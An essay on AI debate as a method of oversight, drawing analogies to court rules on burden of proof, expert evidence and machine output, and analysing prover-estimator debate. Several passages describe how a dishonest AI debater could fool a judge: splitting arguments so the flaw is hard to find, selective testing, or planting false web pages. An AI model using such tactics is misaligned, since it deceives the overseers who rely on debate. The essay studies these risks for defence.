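The honest side may not need to find the flaw if it has outside evidence, which bears on the conclusion independently of the disputed argument. The philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting explains why. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the person who painted it tells you it is white, this rebuts your conclusion by giving you a reason to think the wall isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, this undercuts your reason for thinking it is red. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence of that.

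Locating a flawed step undercuts an argument, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The primality test in the RSA-2048 example rebuts the dishonest debater's conclusion without addressing either of its two claims about factors. The impossibility of perpetual motion rebuts the conclusion of the Bernoulli argument about the two pipes in the same way.

A rebuttal can defeat an argument even if the judge finds no flaw in it. Suppose the argument leaves the judge 90% confident in its conclusion, or odds of 9 to 1. The judge then sees a test result that is 100 times as likely if the conclusion is false. The odds become 9 to 100, and the judge's confidence falls to about 8%. If the result were only three times as likely, the judge would still be 75% confident.

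In a genuine obfuscated argument, the honest side always has some kind of rebuttal, because condition 1 requires it to know that the conclusion is wrong. The rebuttal can still be hard to show to the judge. The judge can run a primality test, but an expert has no easy way to demonstrate a feeling that an answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something by step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalising from data, and they designed debate to check reasoning. Outside evidence can help with both kinds of knowledge, because an experiment tests the expert's answer without requiring the expert to explain it.

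### The Mayfield fingerprint

In 2004, outside evidence overturned a fingerprint match that four examiners had accepted. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes the case in detail. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, killing about 200 people, Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sought help from abroad. An FBI computer search for prints similar to one of them returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the print came from one of the candidates, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

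The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. His passport had expired, and there was no record that he had travelled. Investigators leaned towards the theory that he had touched the bag in the United States and somebody else had taken it to Europe.

On April 13, the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two FBI examiners looked again, and the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" of the match. The Spanish examiners objected mainly that the upper left part of the print didn't fit Mayfield's finger. The FBI attributed that part to a separate touch, possibly by somebody else. After the FBI's unit chief flew to Madrid to make the case, the Spanish laboratory assigned three teams to reexamine the prints. They found seven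 matching features but also differences they couldn't reconcile, and the even pressure across the print suggested a single touch.

Accounts conflict on when the FBI heard about this. The Spanish laboratory's director said he told the FBI's representative in Madrid on May 11 or 12. The representative denied hearing before May 19 that the Spanish had decided against the match.

By then Mayfield was in jail. Reporters had started asking about an American suspect, and the FBI arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, which let the government hold him without charging him with a crime. He told the court that the print wasn't his. On May 17 the judge ordered an independent review, and Mayfield's lawyers picked Kenneth Moses from three experts the FBI's laboratory had recommended. Moses, who had found 16 matching points, testified two days later that the identification had been "quite difficult"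 but that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger.

On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The police had found documents with his name in the remains of an apartment where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up, and they had his fingerprints on file from an immigration matter. His right middle finger matched the print at 14 points and was also consistent with the upper left part of the print. His right thumb matched another print on the bag. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on May 20, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

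The match with Daoud rebutted the FBI's identification of Mayfield. Only one finger had left the print, so strong evidence that it was Daoud's was also strong evidence that it wasn't Mayfield's, even for someone who could find no fault in the FBI's comparison.

Daoud's prints also helped investigators find the errors afterwards, because the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General could use them to tell which features were really in the latent print. Ten of the points the FBI had used also appeared in Daoud's print, so they were genuine, and the two men's fingers were unusually alike. But once the examiners had found those ten, they began to read other features of Mayfield's finger into blurred parts of the latent print. They had also relied on tiny details, such as the shapes of ridge edges, none of which matched Daoud's finger.

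The examiners had also applied one of their own rules too loosely. Under this rule, a single difference between two prints rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. They had explained several differences, and each explanation except the separate touch was plausible by itself. But if five independent explanations are each 80% likely to be right, there is only a 33% chance that all five are.

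The case is not an instance of the obfuscated arguments problem. The FBI believed its own conclusion, so condition 1 fails. The comparison was short enough to check in full, and the Spanish examiners had pointed to the mismatched area in April, so conditions 3 and 4 fail too. Mayfield's position was closer to an honest debater's. He knew he hadn't handled the bag in Madrid, but he could not show what was wrong with the comparison, and the expert his lawyers chose agreed with the FBI.

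The case also shows why adding reviewers may not catch an error. If four examiners each had a 90% chance of catching the error, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases. It is much more likely that the resemblance between the prints misled them all in the same way. The second FBI examiner also knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General couldn't establish whether this influenced him, partly because he declined an interview, but noted that Moses had reached the same conclusion without pressure to support a colleague.

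### When both sides have a rebuttal

The dispute continued even after the match with Daoud. When the judge first heard about the new information from Spain, he didn't think it justified releasing Mayfield immediately. Some FBI examiners were convinced that the print was Daoud's, others that it was Mayfield's, and others that it was two overlapping prints, one from each man. The laboratory withdrew its match with Mayfield by declaring the print too poor to identify anyone. It didn't agree that the print was Daoud's until June, after its examiners had seen the bag and obtained better photographs.

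Those examiners were sincere, but a dishonest side can produce outside evidence of its own. The brake manufacturer could commission 100 small tests, each with a 5% chance of making dangerous brakes look safe. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one test will do so, and the company can show the court only that test, without having forged anything.

The FBI's computer search had a similar effect by accident. The program looks for the prints most like the crime scene print, so if the right person isn't in the database, it returns the closest wrong ones. The FBI's databases held more than 470 million fingerprints. If one in 100 million resembled the print on the bag as closely as Mayfield's did, a search of all of them would find about five such prints on average.

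A rebuttal can also be a long argument. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example could answer the primality test with a 1,024-step argument that the test is unreliable. The honest debater would then have to find the flaw in that argument.

The judge therefore needs evidence that is easy to check and hard to manufacture. A factor of RSA-2048 would be ideal, because one division confirms it and nobody can fake it. Daoud's fingerprints were hard to manufacture, since the police had them on file from an unrelated matter, but experts took several weeks to check them. A study that one side designed and paid for may meet neither requirement.

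A judge can make selective testing harder by having both sides predict the result before the test. Someone neither side controls should then run it, and the judge should see every result. If the two sides agreed beforehand on a single brake test, the manufacturer would have a 5% chance of getting a misleading result.

Doubly-efficient debate allows such tests, since the judge can consult sensor readings or search results as well as people. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results for sources that answer correctly, or at least with the right probabilities. They leave open whether debate still works when a source is wrong about some questions. For example, an AI system that could publish web pages might plant false information for a later search to find.

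### Questions that allow a test

How much outside evidence can help with AI debate depends on the question.

| Question for the AI system | Possible outside evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the water level change when an ice cube with an air bubble melts? | An experiment | The change may be too small to measure |
| Does this program work? | Running it on cases with known answers | Tests can miss rare failures |
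| Will it rain on Friday? | Waiting until Friday | The answer comes too late for anyone who must decide today |
| Does this contract cover flood damage? | A court's ruling | There may never be one |
| Would sales have fallen without last year's price cut? | Sales in similar shops that kept the old price | Nobody can rerun the year |
| Is it safe to carry out this plan? | A small trial | The full plan may fail in ways that the trial doesn't |

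People can test many settled answers in science and engineering by experiment, including the answers to most of the physics puzzles in Barnes and Christiano's research. Anyone who doubted the answer to the ice cube puzzle could watch an ice cube melt.

Software tests are easy to run, but they can miss rare faults, as in the dispute over STRmix. A dishonest programmer could exploit this by writing a program that misbehaves on only one date in the next ten years. Passing a test is then only weak evidence that the program is safe, though failing one would prove that it isn't.

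Later outcomes are useful for training systems on short-term forecasts, because developers can collect thousands of outcomes and reward the systems that were right. They are much less useful for a policy whose effects take 20 years to appear. A developer could train a system on short-term forecasts and hope that it will also be honest and accurate about long-term ones, but the short-term results can't show whether it will be.

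Outside evidence is hardest to get for some of the questions where debate is most needed. Barnes and Christiano want people to be able to reject a dangerous plan before it is carried out. When an AI system recommends a plan because of its consequences, they want the system to tell people what those consequences are. If the plan would do irreversible harm, people have to judge it before they can see the outcome.

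People can still test parts of such a plan. A proposal for a dam might depend on claims about the strength of the rock, which engineers can measure before anyone builds. Suppose that 900 of the 1,024 steps in an obfuscated argument are testable, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Testing all 900 would give an 88% chance of finding the false step. But the dishonest debater chooses how to divide the argument, and it can pick uncertain claims that nobody can test.

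## Who loses in court when an error is suspected but not found?

A judge may have to rule on an argument that nobody has been able to test or refute. Courts can't leave the case open, so they have default rules about which side loses when doubt remains. Under some of these rules, doubt counts against the side making the argument, while under others it counts against a critic who can't identify the error. A party can exploit the second kind by making an obfuscated argument.

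### The burden of proof

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to persuade the fact-finder that the claim is more likely true than not, so the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of tie in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Department of Labor had been deciding some claims for black lung benefits under a "true doubt" rule, which meant that the miner won if the evidence on each side was equal. The Court struck the rule down because federal law put the burden on the person seeking the benefits, so a miner would now lose if the evidence was equal.

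Criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. The trial judge found against him on the civil standard and acknowledged that the evidence might not meet the criminal one. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution required the criminal standard even for a child. In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan wrote that the standards differ because a mistake in favour of one side in a civil case is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, while convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

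Courts usually avoid turning reasonable doubt into a percentage, but Harlan's reasoning implies one. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if it is more than about 91% sure (10 in 11). If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough.

The difference matters a great deal for the argument with 1,024 final steps. A judge who begins at 50% and finds no error in 50 random steps is about 51% confident in the argument, which is enough for a party to win under a literal reading of the civil standard. To reach about 91%, the judge would have to check 922 steps without finding an error.

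Neither standard of proof requires the doubting side to find an error, because a juror can remain unpersuaded without one. The side with the burden of proof doesn't always have to find a fault either. Ida St. John's design defect claim against Toyota could go to a jury even though she hadn't identified a specific defect.

However, the law assigns the burden of proof to a party, regardless of which side makes the long argument. If the brake manufacturer is the defendant, it can present an obfuscated argument that its brakes are safe, and it wins if the jury thinks each side is equally likely to be right. A criminal defendant only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. The burden of proof therefore protects against obfuscation only when the side that bears the burden makes the obfuscated argument.

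### Making the accuser name the lines

In March 2003, the SCO Group, a software company that claimed rights in the Unix operating system, sued IBM, accusing it of putting protected Unix code into Linux, a free operating system. SCO's executives told the press that the company had identified more than a million lines of code derived from its own. SCO also said that some of the copying had been disguised by removing the legal notices and reorganising the programs, which it called "obfuscation".

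IBM asked SCO to identify the lines of code at issue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Order Granting in Part IBM's Motion to Limit SCO's Claims* (2006) describes the two and a half years that followed. In December 2003 and again in March 2004, judges ordered SCO to identify the code, and they then set a final deadline of December 22, 2005. SCO had little basis for calling the demand unreasonable, since its own questions to IBM had asked for "the specific lines and portions of code".

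SCO's final list had 294 items of allegedly misused material. IBM first challenged 201 of them, according to Linux Today's *Wells Grants in Part IBM's Motion to Limit SCO's Claims*, and 198 were still in dispute when Magistrate Judge Brooke Wells ruled in June 2006. A lawyer quoted in eWeek's *SCOs Case at an End?* said SCO had produced 450,000 lines of code without saying which parts contained the methods it accused IBM of taking. One person would need more than 22 years to read them at ten lines an hour, the rate Mark Perlin estimated for TrueAllele.

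Wells barred SCO from using most of the disputed items, 187 according to *SCO Appeals Decision to Limit Claims Against IBM* and 182 according to CRN's *Legal Setback Raises Questions Of SCO's Survival*. She compared IBM to someone stopped outside a department store on suspicion of shoplifting, who would expect to be told eventually what they had supposedly stolen. She based the penalty on more than vagueness, finding that SCO had wilfully failed to comply with the court's orders and that this had harmed IBM's defence. Judge Dale Kimball adopted her order in full, as Pinsent Masons' *SCO's Linux lawsuit gutted by judge* reported.

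The duty to specify made sense here because SCO was in a good position to meet it. SCO had its own Unix code, anyone could read Linux, and IBM had handed over more than 17 gigabytes of source code for just one of IBM's Unix versions. If SCO had found a million derived lines, it could have listed them. Its failure to do so was good evidence against its claims, as Barnes and Christiano's proviso to condition 5 allows.

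The same duty would defeat the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example, who could only guess which of the million intervals contains a factor. The dishonest debater would be in IBM's position and would benefit from a rule designed to protect people from vague accusations.

Under the December 2003 order, if SCO couldn't answer a question, it could instead file a sworn statement describing what it had done to find the answer, who had done the work, what it would try next and when it expected to comply. An honest debater could similarly report that it had run the best known factoring methods for a month without success, which might persuade the judge that its silence about the interval meant little. But a dishonest critic attacking a true argument could truthfully make the same report.

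### Arguments buried in briefs

Courts also expect parties to put their own arguments where a judge can see them. In *United States v. James C. Dunkel* (1991), a tax case, prosecutors argued that Dunkel had lost the right to raise an objection by burying it in one unreasoned paragraph of his appeal brief. The Seventh Circuit agreed that a bare assertion does not preserve a claim, especially in a brief full of other arguments. "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs," it wrote. The court immediately qualified the point, and later courts cite the case more for its general rule than for what happened to Dunkel.

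The First Circuit justified the rule by saying that a judge who does one side's work for it has less time for people who followed the rules. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to the government, which had made an argument in one paragraph of a 59-page filing and never reminded the trial judge of it over the next four years. The Eighth Circuit relied on a similar principle about evidence, under which a judge deciding whether a case needs a trial doesn't have to search the whole record for facts that might help one side.

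These rules work well against a party that hides facts in a large volume of material. It can't put its reasoning in an appendix and later claim that the judge should have found it. The rules do little against an obfuscated argument, because the debater can state every step clearly and in order. They may even help that debater, since a critic who tells the judge that the mistake is somewhere in the record is asking for the kind of search that judges refuse to do.

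The rules also make some people with good claims lose. The Tenth Circuit applied them to McKinzy, who was representing himself in a tax refund dispute, and held that litigants without lawyers must also cite the law and the record to support their arguments. Someone with a sound case may not know how to do this.

### Gaps in an expert's reasoning

The side offering expert evidence has to meet a stricter test before the jury hears it. The modern version dates from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's method was reliable. Judges could consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it went wrong and whether the field accepted it.

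*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) extended this scrutiny to experts' inferences from their data. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after working with fluid contaminated by chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses of PCBs. They also cited four studies of people, but the researchers in one were unwilling to say that PCBs had caused the cancers, and another didn't mention PCBs. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

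In *Joiner*, the experts had to connect their evidence to their conclusion, and they lost because they hadn't. The judge didn't have to show that PCBs were harmless. A judge worried about obfuscation would want doubt to count against the person making the argument, as it did here.

But a judge can apply the test only to a gap they can see, such as the jump from injected mice to an electrician. The 1,024-step argument has no such gap, because all its inferences are valid and only one of its final assertions is false.

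The test can also reject an argument that is more robust than it looks. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, defended experts who weigh many studies together even if no single study is enough. Suppose a judge starts out 10% confident that a chemical causes a disease, and sees five independent studies whose results are each three times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Any one study would raise the judge's confidence only to 25%, but all five would raise it to 96%. A judge who threw out each study for being inconclusive would miss the strength of the combined evidence.

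Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the requirements that grew out of *Daubert*. The expert's testimony must help the fact-finder, rest on enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving the requirements for the jury to weigh. When a judge does that, the jury hears the testimony and the other side has to find its faults in front of them.

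### When the expert is a machine

Rule 702 covers a human expert who relies on an AI system, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who merely reports the system's output. In an example reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules worried that an AI system's unreliability would be, in the words of its chair, Furman, "buried in the program and difficult to detect".

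The committee responded by proposing Rule 707, which would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and was mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring. The Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the concern that only rich litigants could afford the experts the rule would require.

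In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version could take effect for more than three years. The outside specialists the committee consulted in October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

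The revised draft is still useful because it works out who should lose when nobody can explain a machine's conclusion. The side offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output. The exception is a system with a good record, if an expert can describe its training and point to validation studies that show a low error rate.

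That exception is reasonable for a program that compares faces. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 on photographs like those in the case, its answer is good evidence even if nobody can follow the calculation. The exception would be risky for AI debate. A debater that is right about 999 ordinary questions in 1,000 may have been honest on those because honesty was the easiest way to win. Its record is weak evidence of how it will answer a question on which it has a reason to mislead. However, the draft tells judges to ask whether the validation took place in circumstances similar enough to the case, and a test that gave the debater no reason to mislead might fail that requirement.

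The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated by AI. A party who calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The other side would then have to prove that the video was more likely than not genuine. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because few courts have had to deal with the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey reported a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts.

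At the first step, the critic must give a reason to think the video is fake, but doesn't have to identify the altered frames. Proof that the person in the video was in another country that day might be enough. An honest debater with a primality test could meet a requirement like this, although it could never meet the one that defeated SCO. The dishonest debater would then have to prove its conclusion, which it couldn't do.

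### What it costs to reject doubtful arguments

Courts accept that rules like these will sometimes exclude true claims. In *Daubert*, Justice Blackmun acknowledged that judges acting as gatekeepers would occasionally keep genuine scientific insights from a jury. He accepted this because scientists can keep revising their conclusions, while a court has to settle a dispute finally and quickly.

An AI supervisor faces the same trade-off between soundness and completeness. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 long arguments and can't tell which 900 are true and which 100 are obfuscated. Accepting them all means accepting 100 false conclusions, and rejecting them all means losing 900 true ones. Rejecting them all is better only if accepting a false conclusion is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a true one.

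A court can make this choice more comfortably than most supervisors because society has already decided what happens when a case isn't proved. The defendant goes free or keeps the money. An acquittal also doesn't require anyone to believe the defendant is innocent, so the court can decide the case without settling the facts.

Someone deciding whether to let an AI system carry out a plan may be in a similar position. If the plan could do irreversible harm and nothing bad happens without it, the supervisor can treat it like a criminal charge and reject it unless the case for it is overwhelming. This works less well when delay is also dangerous, as when the plan is a response to a fast-spreading disease. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to act may then lead the supervisor to take the larger risk. Barnes and Christiano suspect that many important decisions have no short or robust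 justification. If they are right, the problem is worse, because the supervisor would often reject good plans.

The problem is even harder in training, because a developer who uses the judge's decisions as a training signal can't treat "not proved" as a neutral result if the debater loses points for it. A system that loses whenever its case is too long to check will learn to avoid true answers that need long arguments and to prefer answers that are easy to defend. If the developer instead gives both sides zero points when the judge can't decide, a debater that is likely to lose has a reason to obfuscate, because zero points is better than a loss.

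The rule would also change the mix of arguments, because training will produce more obfuscated arguments if they win. Once they make up half of the 1,000, accepting every argument lets in 500 false conclusions instead of 100. Lawyers adapt to rules too, but they usually have to work with the facts of a client's case, while a debater can invent whatever subclaims suit it.

The supervisor also has to decide who carries the burden of proof, since a debate over Alaska and Bali has no plaintiff. Prover-estimator debate puts most of it on the side that builds the argument. A two-step rule like the draft deepfake rule would reject an argument only after the critic had produced outside evidence against it. Suppose critics could do this for 80 of the 100 obfuscated arguments, and could find misleading evidence against 45 of the 900 true ones. If the judge rejected every argument challenged this way,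 it would lose 45 truths, instead of the 900 it would lose by rejecting everything, but would accept 20 falsehoods. That is better unless accepting a falsehood is more than about 43 times as bad as losing a truth, which could easily be the case for an irreversible plan but clearly isn't for a holiday recommendation.

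## Would legal proof meet the condition set by the proposed repair for AI debate?

Prover-estimator debate lets a critic say that a long argument probably contains a mistake, without having to find it. In return, the side that builds the argument has to use one that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who designed the protocol, name legal arguments among those likely to meet this condition. Many findings of fact probably do, because several pieces of evidence support them. A whole legal claim meets it less well, because the claim fails if any required part is false.

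### How the protocol works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol as a preprint in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to name a mistake. Its job, as Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), is to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate goes like this:

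1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. If these new probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, the prover gains when the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses when it is in the other direction.
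5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, the judge checks the chosen subclaim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game whose stakes rise with each round. The prover can gain only by knowing where the estimator is wrong and in which direction.

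Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, the honest side would have to guess and lose 99 times in 100. Under the proposed repair, the estimator gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false.

The prover picks a subclaim for the judge to check and says the estimator's 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.01. In the remaining case, it has picked the false one and loses 0.99. Its average gain is (0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.99), which is zero. If it says 99% is too high, the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero.

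The estimator's probabilities also have to be consistent. It correctly gave the false claim a probability near zero, but 100 independent subclaims at 99% each would all be true about 37% of the time. The rules solve this by letting each probability depend on the subclaims before it. The estimator gives the first subclaim a 1 in 100 chance of being false. If the first is true, the second has a 1 in 99 chance, and so on, until the last is certain to be false if all the others are true. Each subclaim still has a 1% chance of being false overall, but there is no chance that all 100 are true. Barnes and Christiano's earlier rules used the same device for a debater who knows that one of two claims is false but not which.

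A prover that could find the false subclaim would do much better, since it could pick that one, say that 99% was too high and gain 0.99. The proof deals with this by letting the estimator use the prover's abilities, so that the estimator could first spot anything the prover could. As with shared access to a debater's reasoning, this works only if the two systems are similar.

### What the theorem guarantees

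Under the soundness result, whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator with modestly more computing power can limit the prover's average reward. The limit is roughly a baseline reward multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore get little more than 60% of the baseline.

By the completeness result, a truthful prover can get close to the full baseline whatever the estimator does, provided the prover knows the right answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Together, the two results make honesty the prover's best policy when good arguments are available.

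The repair remains sound even if a developer wrongly assumes that the arguments in some field are stable. Honest provers may then lose rewards they deserve, but dishonest ones still can't profit from obfuscation. The repair therefore has the same drawback as relying on a judge who distrusts fragile arguments, but it requires much less of the critic.

These results are less useful to a court than to an AI developer. They describe average rewards over many debates, which is what a developer needs for training. But a litigant cares about one case, and the results don't show that a judge can tell who is right in any particular debate.

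The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. It constructs the strategy by correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could detect an error, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody would have during training. Training would have to find such a strategy some other way, and an early experiment suggests this is hard. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked Barnes whether she thought a proof of existence was too weak to matter in practice.

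### What stability means

Suppose a step in an argument uses a fixed rule to derive a conclusion from *q* subclaims, and an estimator answers each subclaim wrongly with probability at most *e*. The errors may be correlated in any way. The step has a stability value of ρ if, for every *e*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × *e*. A low value means that errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

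To calculate ρ, list every set of subclaims whose joint failure would reverse the conclusion. Give each set *B* a weight *w*(*B*), without letting the weights of the sets that contain any one subclaim add up to more than 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight you can reach:

ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*), where Σ *w*(*B*) over the sets containing subclaim *i* is at most 1, for every *i*.

Mathematicians already had a name for this quantity, fractional block sensitivity. When all the subclaims count equally, ρ is *q*/*k*, where *q* is the number of true subclaims and *k* is the smallest number of failures that would overturn the conclusion.

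For example, if 20 studies all find that a drug works, and the conclusion would hold unless at least five of them were wrong, the stability value is 20/5, or 4. If the estimator has a 10% chance of being wrong about each study, the conclusion has up to a 40% chance of being wrong. The worst case occurs when the errors come in blocks. If the studies fall into four groups of five, and each group fails as a whole 10% of the time but never together with another group, then each study is wrong 10% of the time and the conclusion is wrong 40% of the time. If the errors were independent, five or more studies would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

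The definition allows for the worst pattern of errors because a dishonest estimator can choose its own errors. For example, if the stability value is 4 and there is one round of splitting, the stakes might be 1/16 for the opening estimate, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's check. If an honest prover defends a true claim and the estimator gives the claim a 60% chance of being true instead of 100%, the prover loses 0.025 on average, which is a sixteenth of the 0.4 error.

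The estimator then has to give probabilities for the subclaims, which are all true. If it gives each one 100%, they imply 100% for the claim, and the prover gains a quarter of the 0.4 discrepancy, or 0.1. If it lowers them enough to be consistent with 60%, at least one must be off by 0.1 or more, and the prover gains at least 0.1 by taking that one to the judge. In both cases, the estimator loses more than it gained from its opening lie.

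With a stability value of 40, the estimator could lower its estimate for each subclaim by just one percentage point and still be consistent with 60%, so the prover would recover only 0.01. To make up for this, the stakes could rise more steeply, by a factor of 40 each round, but the baseline reward would then shrink from 1/16 to 1/1,600.

The 2025 version used a stricter definition, which required errors to shrink as they passed from the subclaims to the conclusion. No argument can meet that requirement if errors can coincide freely, because an estimator that is wrong about every important subclaim at once with probability *e* is also wrong about the conclusion with probability *e*. So ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow, but the baseline reward falls as they do.

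### Applying the test to legal arguments

Suppose five witnesses, standing in different places, all say that a car ran a red light. If the fact-finder goes with the majority, the answer changes only if at least three of them are wrong, so the stability value is 5/3, or about 1.7. The protocol handles this kind of argument well, and trials contain many like it.

Now suppose five of the nine witnesses say the light was red and four say it was green. A mistake by any one of the five would reverse the majority, so the value is 5. The 50 papers out of 99 in Li and colleagues' example have a value of 50 for the same reason. Pooling evidence makes a finding stable only if the evidence is fairly one-sided.

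A legal claim is a conjunction of elements, each of which the plaintiff has to prove. In the brake case, these might be that the brakes were defective, that the manufacturer was responsible for the defect, that the defect caused the crash and that the crash caused the injuries. A conjunction of *q* true parts has a stability value of *q*, because any one part, if false, would overturn the conclusion. Four elements therefore give a value of 4.

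Chains of custody, the records of everyone who held a piece of evidence between its collection and the trial, can be much longer. If twenty people handled a blood sample, and the case depends on nobody having swapped or contaminated it, there are twenty links and the stability value is 20.

The table shows what happens in each example if every part has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Argument | Stability value | Chance the conclusion is wrong, worst pattern of errors | Chance it is wrong, unrelated errors |
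|---|---|---|---|
| Five witnesses who agree | 1.7 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| Nine witnesses split five to four | 5 | 5% | 4.7% |
| Twenty drug studies, five failures needed | 4 | 4% | 0.0001% |
| A claim with four elements | 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| A chain of custody with twenty links | 20 | 20% | 18% |

The drug studies and the four-element claim have the same stability value, but if errors are unrelated, the studies can be much safer than that value indicates, because it would take five mistakes to change the result and five unrelated mistakes are very unlikely. The four-element claim can't be much safer than its value indicates, since one mistake among the elements is enough to change the result.

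The values also multiply as an argument gets deeper, so needing every element remains a problem even when the evidence for each is strong. If each of the four elements rests on evidence with a value of 4, a 1% error in each piece of evidence can become a 4% error in each element and a 16% error in the whole claim.

A defendant who denies the claim has an easier task. If the brakes weren't defective, the plaintiff's case fails regardless of the other elements. The defendant's conclusion has a stability value of 1, since only an error about the brakes could overturn it. But the completeness result still requires the honest side to know the answers to its subclaims. A defendant who knew that some element was false, but not which one, would not meet this requirement.

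The corrected theorem allows conjunctions, but the baseline reward shrinks as they get longer. If the prover keeps splitting a conjunction in half, each split has a stability value of 2, and after *d* rounds the baseline reward is 1/2^(*d*+1) of the highest stake. This is 1/8 for four elements, 1/64 for twenty links and 1/2,048 for the argument with 1,024 final steps. A smaller reward makes it harder for training to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones.

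The amount of computation the estimator needs is also a problem. The theorem's bound on it grows with the inverse square of the required precision, which has to be finer than the baseline reward. For the 1,024-step conjunction, this gives a factor of more than four million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimator needs less computation than reading all 1,024 steps. Splitting into larger groups doesn't help much either, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false answers within a group, and a group of twenty links has more than a million.

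A judge does not need the protocol for four elements or even twenty links, since someone can go through them one at a time. The protocol would be more useful for the large body of evidence supporting the elements, where its success would depend on how the evidence fits together. A thousand sales records that all show the same trend could be very stable. An accountant's reconstruction of a fraud, in which each transfer matters only if the previous one happened, could be as fragile as a chain of custody.

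A verdict can add some instability of its own. Two people who put the probability of a claim at 51% and 49% almost agree about the evidence, but under the civil standard they reach opposite verdicts. That small difference would matter little in a debate about how likely the claim is, but it would decide a debate about which side should win.

### The conjunction paradox

Legal scholars have long argued about how a court should treat a claim when each part is probable but the whole is not. If a plaintiff proves four independent elements, each with a probability of 0.8, every element meets the civil standard of more likely than not. But the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the claim as a whole is more likely false than true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen emphasized this problem in the 1970s, and the legal scholar Clermont calls it the "infamous conjunction paradox".

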